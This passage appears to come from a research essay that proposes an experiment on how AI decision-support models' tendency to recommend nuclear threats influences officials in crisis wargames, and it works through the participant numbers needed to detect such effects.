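Jensen and colleagues leave the question of how models' tendencies affect people's decisions to future research. Tao's experiment comes closest to answering it, but Tao wrote the AI's recommendation, and few participants had any connection to the military.

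The test is feasible because the tools and some willing players already exist. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes wargames in which participants use AI assistants. Rautenbach notes that the decision-support systems of most interest are classified, so outside researchers would probably have to use public models instead.

An obvious experiment would give half the officials a model that often recommends nuclear threats and the other half a model that rarely does, but it would need many participants. Suppose officials would threaten nuclear use in 10% of crises without advice, and would follow the model's recommendation one time in five. The most and least forceful models in the CSIS questionnaire chose nuclear options 23% and 8% of the time, so officials advised by them would make threats in about 12.6% and 9.6% of crises. Detecting that difference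 reliably would take about 1,700 officials per group if each made one decision.

Researchers could instead pick a crisis in which one model recommends a nuclear threat and the other recommends restraint. If officials responded to advice in the same way, 28% of those advised by the first model would make the threat, compared with 8% of those advised by the second, and about 60 officials per group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would still need to record beliefs as well as choices, and to include a group with a human adviser. The experiment would measure how often officials adopt a model's advice, and the questionnaire already measures how often each model gives that kind of advice.
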